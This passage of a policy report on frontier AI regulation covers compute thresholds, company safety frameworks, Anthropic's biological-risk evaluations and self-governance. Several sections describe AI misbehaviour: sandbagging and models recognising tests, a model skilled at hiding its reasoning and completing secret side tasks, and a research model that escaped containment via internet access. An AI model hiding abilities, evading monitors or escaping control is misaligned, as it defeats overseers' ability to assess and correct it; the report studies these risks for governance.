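These numbers are almost certainly too low. An Epoch AI list ending around mid-2025 already has 33 models above 10²⁵. The list also differs on which models are above the American line. It puts GPT-4.5 below the line, at 6.4 × 10²⁵, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 above it, at 1.5 × 10²⁶, though Epoch labels the second figure speculative. Developers often don't publish their compute, so Epoch infers many of its figures from benchmark scores. Such estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to move GPT-4.5 across the line.

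Projections from the spring of 2025 were much higher. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave medians of 81 models above 10²⁶ and 165 above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. If these projections are roughly right, the true number above the American threshold is already in double figures.

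Regulators depend on developers to tell them who is covered. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that no regime has an independent technical way to verify the compute a developer reports or to find undisclosed training runs. Erben, Negele and colleagues, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, discuss partial remedies, such as comparing several ways of measuring the same run, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. They also propose that developers notify the regulator when they commit the resources for a run, before training starts.

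### Compute as a first filter

The main arguments about compute thresholds date from 2024. Heim and Koessler defended the thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), arguing that compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. They granted that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and wanted to use it only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, called the thresholds shortsighted. According to Ansari's summary in *Beyond Training* (2026), she argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore what people can get out of a model after training.

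Events since then have mostly supported Hooker. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. Such models do better on many tasks when they use more computing power to answer (inference compute). None of the threshold regimes Ansari compared counts inference compute. The smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Epoch AI thinks it probably took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so it would probably have fallen below even the EU's threshold.

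Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that can try many times, though these figures are illustrative, not measured. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) agrees that small models can emulate larger ones this way, but only within limits. The extra attempts also cost money for every question, which matters less to someone who needs one weapon design than to someone running a business.

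Training has also become more efficient. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model at the time, but assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models like GPT-5. Some people suspect xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, transfers capabilities using much less compute than it took to develop them. An earlier version of New York's bill had a special test for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, probably because of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Legislators removed that test. CSIS notes that it would not have covered a small, powerful model made by another technique.

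A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is still a good reason to examine a model, at least until such runs become routine. But falling below that threshold is no longer much evidence that a model is safe. Ansari similarly concludes that compute thresholds are useful for screening but cannot be the whole regulatory regime.

### Small models and Governor Newsom's objection

Governor Newsom raised the problem of small models when he vetoed S.B. 1047 in September 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of at least $100 million, as well as fine-tuned models above 10²⁵ operations that cost at least $10 million. Newsom warned of "a false sense of security", because "[s]maller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". A year later he signed S.B. 53, which has the same 10²⁶ threshold. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models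 from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need another law. An earlier draft would have required the attorney general to send legislators a proposal if that happened, but they dropped the clause.

A lower compute threshold could cover small general-purpose models, but specialised models need a separate rule based on what they can do or what data they learned from. California's law covers only models with broad training data and a wide range of uses, so it would exclude a model trained only on biological data, whatever its size. The FRONTIER Act has the same restriction. Even without that restriction, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP might not cover any biology models, because Epoch AI looked for ones above that level and found none.

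The problem is pressing because other developers are only months behind the leaders. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had been four months behind the best closed ones since January, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap at six to seven months in October. Some of the open-weight models that trail the leaders may be large enough to count as frontier models. Still, if rules cover only the leading companies, society may have less than a year before a dangerous capability is available elsewhere.

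Lowering the threshold for catastrophic-risk duties to 10²³ FLOP, where the EU's basic documentation and copyright duties begin, would mostly burden developers of harmless models. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above that level. Designation is much better targeted, since a regulator can cover one dangerous model without covering the rest. However, companies can't be sure in advance whether the rules will apply to them, and the regulator has to notice the dangerous model in time.

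### Regulating companies rather than models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose making the company the main target of regulation. Dean Ball wrote the paper with Ketan Ramakrishnan before he joined the White House science office. The argument has five premises:

1. Training compute is a poor proxy for danger and is getting harder to define. Should it include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a run that crashed? If a model keeps learning after release, does every use count as training? States could answer differently, and developers could arrange their training to stay just below the line.
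2. Nobody has found a better trigger based on models. Researchers still disagree about how to measure dangerous properties, and a law that applied only to models known to have them would give developers a reason not to look.
3. Rules on how people use AI cannot do the job. A model may learn to deceive during training, and its users can neither detect nor fix that. Rules on uses also affect far more people. Under a Texas bill, H.B. 1709, a small business might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media.
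4. Some risks come from the company as a whole. A spy could steal an algorithmic secret, an employee could sabotage safety systems, or dozens of small models could work together as a dangerous system.
5. Frontier companies are few, perhaps five to ten in the United States, and they change more slowly than their models. American law already regulates many banks and insurers as companies, because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

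Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that a law should cover companies based on their characteristics. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It has no revenue test, so it would cover Birch, which spends an average of $4 billion a year.

One objection to a spending threshold is that a company could avoid it by splitting its spending among several legal entities. Proponents reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat entities under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. The California, New York and federal texts all count affiliates to prevent such splitting.

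A more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. For everyone else, they admit, "we do not have any very good answer", though they favour investing heavily in making infrastructure resilient.

The fourth premise is the most convincing. It shows that the duties should cover the whole company, including its security and staff, but a law can do that and still use compute to decide which companies it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept such a hybrid as a sensible intermediate step, and the FRONTIER Act largely takes this approach.

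The fifth premise has held up less well. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some of that went on serving customers rather than development, but spending thresholds evidently go out of date quickly too. They also raise problems of definition, such as how to divide the cost of chips used both to train models and to answer users' questions. Their lasting advantage is that a billion dollars remains a lot of money, whereas 10²⁶ operations get cheaper every year, so smaller companies become able to afford them.

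### Changing the thresholds

All these numbers will need revision. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check this. The EU's AI Act allows for updating the compute threshold but, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, has no automatic formula for doing so.

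Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. Extending the law to small companies would therefore take a vote in Congress, but the government could exempt developers whose models are no longer near the frontier.

But the restriction conflicts with the bill's own criteria. The official is supposed to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. If such advances let a developer build a model as capable as Mythos with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the official would need to lower the compute threshold to meet the criteria, but could only leave it unchanged or raise it. The bill's definition of a frontier model also has no exception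 for models below the threshold that the government considers dangerous, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. Congress could avoid this by letting the official designate such models individually and giving their developers a right to object, as the EU does.

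## How a company safety framework works

A developer covered by a frontier AI law usually has to publish a safety framework that sets out which capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what safeguards follow. Companies were writing these frameworks before any law required them, and Anthropic issued its first in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for the California and New York laws and the EU AI Act.

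Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to version 2 on 15 April 2025 and still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. xAI's Risk Management Framework, from August 2025, is lighter than the other three.

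Besides their voluntary safety frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI keep documents that explain how they comply with California and EU rules. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves the statutory definitions to the compliance document. A promise in a voluntary framework may have no legal force, so anyone who wants to hold a company to a promise has to check which document contains it.

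### Naming a danger and setting a threshold

A company first decides which capabilities to track. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement qualify. OpenAI puts less understood dangers, including autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), in a separate research category. Requiring a danger to be measurable keeps the framework workable, but a serious danger that no one can yet measure gets weaker treatment.

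The next step is to set a threshold, the level of capability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and then to use it. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. There might be a few hundred such specialists.

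Anthropic and OpenAI both compare a model with older technology. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 for CB-2. The older baseline matters because if a company compared each model only with the previous one, every release might add just a little help, and no model would ever cross the threshold even if the combined help from all releases became dangerous.

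The table sets out the four companies' thresholds for biological weapons.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of weapon | Replaces the scarce experts needed to develop a new one |
| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the making of a threat without human intervention |
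| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| xAI | No capability threshold; the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | None |

Anthropic and OpenAI set similar lower thresholds. Google DeepMind's lower threshold depends on how much harm would probably follow, so its staff must also estimate who would misuse the model and how.

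xAI's criterion measures whether the model refuses, and its number is much easier to check than a phrase like "significantly help". However, it tells outsiders little about what happens when a refusal fails. Suppose someone rephrases a question 20 times and each version has an independent 5% chance of getting an answer. The chance of at least one answer is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, and one answer does not make a weapon, but a low average rate of answering is weak protection against a persistent user.

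### Tests, safeguards and the decision

Companies combine several kinds of tests. Automated tests give the model questions or long tasks. In red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and rate what they receive. Uplift trials measure how much better people do a task with the model than without it. Testers often use a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal could look like a lack of ability. Google DeepMind also uses early-warning tests to flag a model before it reaches the threshold.

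Some safeguards limit what users can get from a model, and others protect its weights from theft. For a model at CB-1, Anthropic promises classifiers (separate AI systems that screen prompts and answers in real time), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security controls.

Anthropic's policy lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. For CB-2, the industry column recommends security at roughly level 4 of a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. That level should stop most operations by the world's leading hacking organisations. The industry recommendations are much stricter than the company's own plans, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if other developers don't. Its first policy, by contrast, committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

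The company then decides whether to go ahead. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the executives responsible for growth also make the main judgement about safety. Anthropic's staff experts write a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust must give explicit approval only if a decision to proceed rests largely on the argument that other companies' models make much of the danger unavoidable. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide with oversight from a board committee.

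A company needs to decide separately whether to use a model internally, because employees can misuse an unreleased model and the model may help build its successor. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment (pursuing aims its developers did not intend) or automated research than any it has already analysed. This gives outsiders some warning, but Anthropic may already be using the model when the analysis appears.

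### Biological risk in Anthropic's 2026 models

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and blocks high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it. Anthropic published a report with the release, the *System Card* (2026), which gives the evidence on biological weapons in detail.

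Three automated tests addressed CB-1. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. It scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, far above the experts' average of 0.221. In the third test, it had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into dangerous viruses and get past DNA suppliers' screening. It met every criterion for one of ten pathogens, but Anthropic's mildest level of concern requires meeting them for all ten. Anthropic found it hard to be certain that the model had reached CB-1 but treated it as if it had, as with earlier models.

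For CB-2, Anthropic relied heavily on experts, who developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists gave it a 3, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it a 0. Nobody gave it a 4. The model proposed few new ideas, made errors of scale, and gave yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. It corrected itself readily when challenged, but a user without expertise might not notice the errors.

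One exercise, however, suggested that a model can substitute for scarce expertise. Frontier Design Group, an outside evaluator, had five teams spend 16 hours planning how to protect crops from an invented pathogen. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The result is still some way short of CB-2, because ordinary specialists are not world leaders and a written plan for defending crops is much easier to produce than a working weapon.

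Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, but still applied the expanded restrictions on dual-use biology (research that can serve both medicine and weapons) that it had chosen for the previous version, Mythos 5. It judged the remaining risk from known types of weapon to be low but not negligible.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion. The new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Anthropic applied the expanded safeguards again.

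Anthropic then announced Mythos 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In a new planning exercise, 13 of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again found the model below CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have changed it. He also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

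Each decision looks reasonable alone, but the series is less reassuring. When Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Each later model then differed modestly from its predecessor. A fixed baseline is supposed to prevent such drift, but it works only if testers keep comparing models against it instead of against the last model. Anthropic could help by publishing in advance which results would place a model above CB-2.

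Crossing the CB-2 threshold would matter less for Fable's users than for security and for Mythos, the version with looser safeguards. If a model crosses it, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on the most likely threats, and it has already widened the protections.

The early restrictions also blocked some harmless questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology. If most of those blocks had stopped harmless questions, the original safeguard was poorly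 suited to its aim, though starting strict and loosening later is defensible when allowing a dangerous query could be catastrophic.

### What the tests cannot establish

An outsider with enough access can check whether a company ran the tests and applied the safeguards its framework promised. But the framework's wording often leaves the company to judge whether those tests and safeguards were good enough. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

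A test that finds a dangerous ability is much stronger evidence than one that doesn't, because the testers may have failed to draw the ability out. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Even the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on dual-use biology tasks, though Anthropic does not think this changed its conclusions.

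High scores can also mislead. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA-fragment test because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory. Human judges avoid some of these problems, but they are expensive and may disagree as widely as the chemists did. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes how much the CB-2 decision depended on such labour-intensive tests.

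The results are even harder to interpret if a model can tell that it is being tested. It might behave well only because it suspects that someone is watching, or hide an ability in order to avoid restrictions (sandbagging). Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1, but this is less reassuring because the model is among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. The problem affects tests of a model's intentions more than tests of its capabilities, because a model can hide an ability but cannot fake one it lacks.

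Safeguards also change after testing. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular testing of models from ten developers on 542 hazardous and harmless biology prompts. Most models' scores were steady from early October to early November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. That was probably good for biologists, but a system card from launch day would no longer accurately describe what the model would answer.

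### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Readers given only a list of test scores would have to work out for themselves why the scores should reassure them. The nuclear and offshore oil industries used safety cases long before AI companies did.

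Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses this structure for misalignment. One of its claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not detected. Four smaller claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the actual training methods and an assessment of the models' behaviour. In each of these, Anthropic rates the danger only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

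Several weaker pieces of evidence can support a stronger conclusion, but only if they don't share a flaw. Suppose two tests each miss a dangerous model one time in five. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss it one time in 25. But if the model fools both by recognising that it is being tested, both will miss it one time in five, so the second test adds nothing. The report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This could affect more than one of the four supporting claims, so it deserves more weight than a single item on a list suggests.

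New evidence can also weaken a safety case. By the time it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Readers can at least see which claim an incident weakens when the argument is written down.

Google DeepMind's framework already required a safety case before release for a model that had reached one of its thresholds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that version 2 listed possible safeguards but generally did not state how confident OpenAI had to be that they worked, so it was not much of a commitment. Safety cases address this weakness by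 requiring the company to argue that its safeguards work well enough. They still need a reviewer who is willing to reject a bad argument, and a company reviewing its own case has commercial reasons to accept it.

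## Can companies govern themselves?

Under self-governance, the company that writes a safety framework also judges whether it has kept to it, and can rewrite it at any time. The case for trusting companies with this power has four premises:

1. Developers know their models best. They have the weights, the training records and the people who built the system, and a government inspector starts with none of these.
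2. A company can change its rules in days, while a law can take years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a full day to say hello.
3. Safety pays. A company with a bad record loses customers and recruits, pays more for insurance, and may have to compensate its victims.
4. Outsiders can check public promises and embarrass a company that breaks them.

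Critics reply that most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who neither own the company nor buy from it, so the company has too little reason to prevent one. They add that competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because a rival can release its model while they are still testing theirs. And if a company can rewrite its own promises, it can stop following them whenever it wants.

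Nobody denies that an accident would hurt the company that caused it, or that delay costs money. Much of the disagreement is about which loss is bigger.

### Why two companies might both cut safety

Suppose two companies, Ash and Elm, each earn $10 billion a year if both are careful. A company that cuts its safety work can release models sooner, and if its rival is still careful, it takes $3 billion of business from the rival. But each company that cuts also makes an accident more likely, and an accident would bring lawsuits and scare customers away from the whole industry. Each company's cuts therefore cost both companies an expected $2 billion a year.

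The table shows yearly profits in billions of dollars, with Ash's first.

| | Elm is careful | Elm cuts safety |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ash is careful | 10, 10 | 5, 11 |
| Ash cuts safety | 11, 5 | 6, 6 |

If Elm is careful, Ash earns 11 by cutting and 10 by not cutting. If Elm cuts, Ash earns 6 by cutting and 5 by not cutting. Whatever Elm does, Ash earns more by cutting, and the same is true of Elm. So both cut and earn 6, when both could have earned 10 by being careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table also leaves out harm to the public. If each company that cuts adds $20 billion a year in expected harm to outsiders, neither company's profits reflect it.

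Self-governance can still work if accidents cost the company responsible much more. If cutting cost Ash $4 billion a year instead of $2 billion, it would earn only $9 billion by cutting against a careful rival, so it would stay careful. Self-governance can also work if the companies keep watching each other. If Elm responds to any cutting by cutting for good, Ash gains $1 billion in the first year by cutting but loses $4 billion in every later one, so it does better by staying careful unless it values next year's profits at less than a fifth of this year's. But Elm has to notice the cutting, and Ash has to believe that the later years matter. A company may not believe this if it expects this year's race to decide who owns the market.

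A binding rule changes the payoffs directly. Cutting is worth $1 billion to Ash whatever Elm does, so an expected penalty of more than $1 billion makes cutting unprofitable. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed $2 billion. The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a violation that lasts a year. That would be too little here unless the government found several violations at once.

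Under a rule that works, each of the two companies earns 10 instead of 6, so a developer may be sincere when it asks Congress to regulate it.

### What happened to the promises of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, covering subjects including testing, protecting model weights and reporting what models can do. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. For model weight security, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

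A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, not that a company broke its promise. The companies had mostly not agreed to publish how they complied, and they had good reasons not to describe their defences against theft. Some signatories don't build many models, so they had few weights to protect. The high scores are hard to interpret too, because OpenAI might have done most of these things without promising anything. The study is much better evidence that nobody could tell whether companies were keeping their promises. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House had set up no way to monitor them.

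The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific. Signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they couldn't keep below those thresholds. They also promised to publish a safety framework, which is easy to check. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories, including three Chinese companies, had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

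The other 12 companies published frameworks that varied widely in quality. SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, scored them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports a median score of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

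SaferAI used demanding criteria, some of them its own, and young industries do badly when compared with established ones. The scores also measure what a company's framework promises rather than what the company does, so a careful company with a short framework would score badly. Comparing AI companies with each other avoids the first problem. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Each of those practices was already in some company's framework, so it is hard to argue that they were all impractical.

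The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, grades companies on their wider conduct as well as their documents. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got Ds. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control systems far more capable than today's. The grades are expert judgements from a campaigning group, but its ranking of the leading companies is broadly similar to SaferAI's.

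These ratings, which all predate the events of 2026, undermine the premise that outsiders can check promises, at least when the promises are as vague as these were. The frameworks often use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", and nobody can tell whether a company has broken a promise to consider something.

### How companies changed their frameworks

Companies have loosened the promises that would burden them most. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

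In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model had to meet to exclude some sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it made a bigger change, dropping its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind. It gave three reasons: the science of testing had left it unclear how dangerous models were, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

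That last argument is a good one, because a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals carry on. Ash would reason the same way if it expected Elm to cut. But a promise to pause was valuable precisely because it applied when pausing was expensive. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry. One company can lower the standard for all the others if each is allowed to match the least careful.

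Companies have also tightened their rules, mostly on procedure and disclosure:

- Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 added harmful manipulation and models that might resist shutdown, and extended safety reviews to large internal uses.
- Anthropic replaced its pause commitment with regular public Risk Reports and a published roadmap of safety goals. In September 2026 it promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's.
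- For its Astra model, OpenAI began to monitor everything the model does in training and evaluation, including its written reasoning, and made an alignment test compulsory before wider internal use. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open*, describes both measures.

By late 2026, outsiders could learn more about what the leading companies were doing, but had fewer firm promises about when those companies would stop. This is a reasonable trade if someone can act on the information, but under self-governance the one able to act is usually the company itself.

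### When companies did hold back

The strongest evidence for self-governance is that companies have sometimes put themselves at a disadvantage when nobody forced them to. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

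No legislature could have acted that fast, and a regulator would first have had to find out about the escape, so the pauses support the claims about speed and knowledge. They also show that the simple payoff table is too pessimistic. Real companies employ people who care about safety, and an executive who has just watched a model escape also has selfish reasons to be careful.

But the second pause lasted only 11 days, and OpenAI alone decided when its fixes were good enough. It also came only after containment had failed. A six-month pause while a rival caught up would be a much harder test, and no leading developer has faced it.

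Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict Mythos was also costly, since it kept a very capable model from most paying customers. It shows that a developer can find a danger before release and act on it. The agreements that let CAISI test models before release give US officials some of the knowledge that only developers used to have, but they don't require companies to follow the officials' advice or keep cooperating.

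### Do markets reward safety?

Anthropic's founders bet that companies can govern themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practice at one company spreads to others. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

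The mechanism is plausible, because skilled AI researchers are scarce and can choose where to work. In Wang and colleagues' study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, had the six highest scores. This fits the idea that companies copy each other, but the six were also among the largest companies and the earliest to sign. Amodei's own evidence is an anecdote that he has an interest in believing, and he concedes that commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom is "very real". Recruits can also reward only what they can see, such as a published policy or a well-known safety team, and they are much less likely to learn that a company spent two days on a test instead of two weeks.

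Insurance should work better, since an insurer can inspect a company and charge it for taking risks. So far, insurers have been more inclined to avoid covering AI. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from their business policies, which would remove their reason to price those risks.

The threat of a lawsuit gives companies a good reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but a weak one to prevent the disasters that frontier AI laws address. A company worth $200 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay at most a fifth of it, so its owners have little financial reason to care about the other $800 billion. Victims also have to prove that the model caused the harm, which is hard if an attacker used several tools.

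### The companies' own calls for limits

In the autumn of 2026, the leading companies said that self-governance was not enough. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote on 9 September that AI-accelerated research "demands more than voluntary commitments". He noted that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules. He wanted mandatory national requirements, for which OpenAI has published a blueprint, and industry standards to complement the law. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including some it had earlier declined to support.

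A few days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower capabilities progress so that safety work could keep up. His November essay went further and proposed legislation that included audits and speed limits.

There are reasons to doubt the companies' motives. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower race could protect its lead. OpenAI's politics have been mixed. In April, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI praised some of OpenAI's policy ideas but pointed to its executives' role in Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for industry-friendly rules, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). Karpf's point is a good argument against letting Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,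 decide how fast AI development should go. It isn't a good argument against having a limit, because a rule can serve both the public and Anthropic.

President Trump responded with another set of promises, a White House accord on "super intelligence" that six AI companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

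In their 30 November essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while accepting that competition drives progress. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

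They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word fragment a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Researchers often use its natural logarithm, called the loss, which would be about 1.39 here. The measurement comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, when the model learns from large amounts of text.

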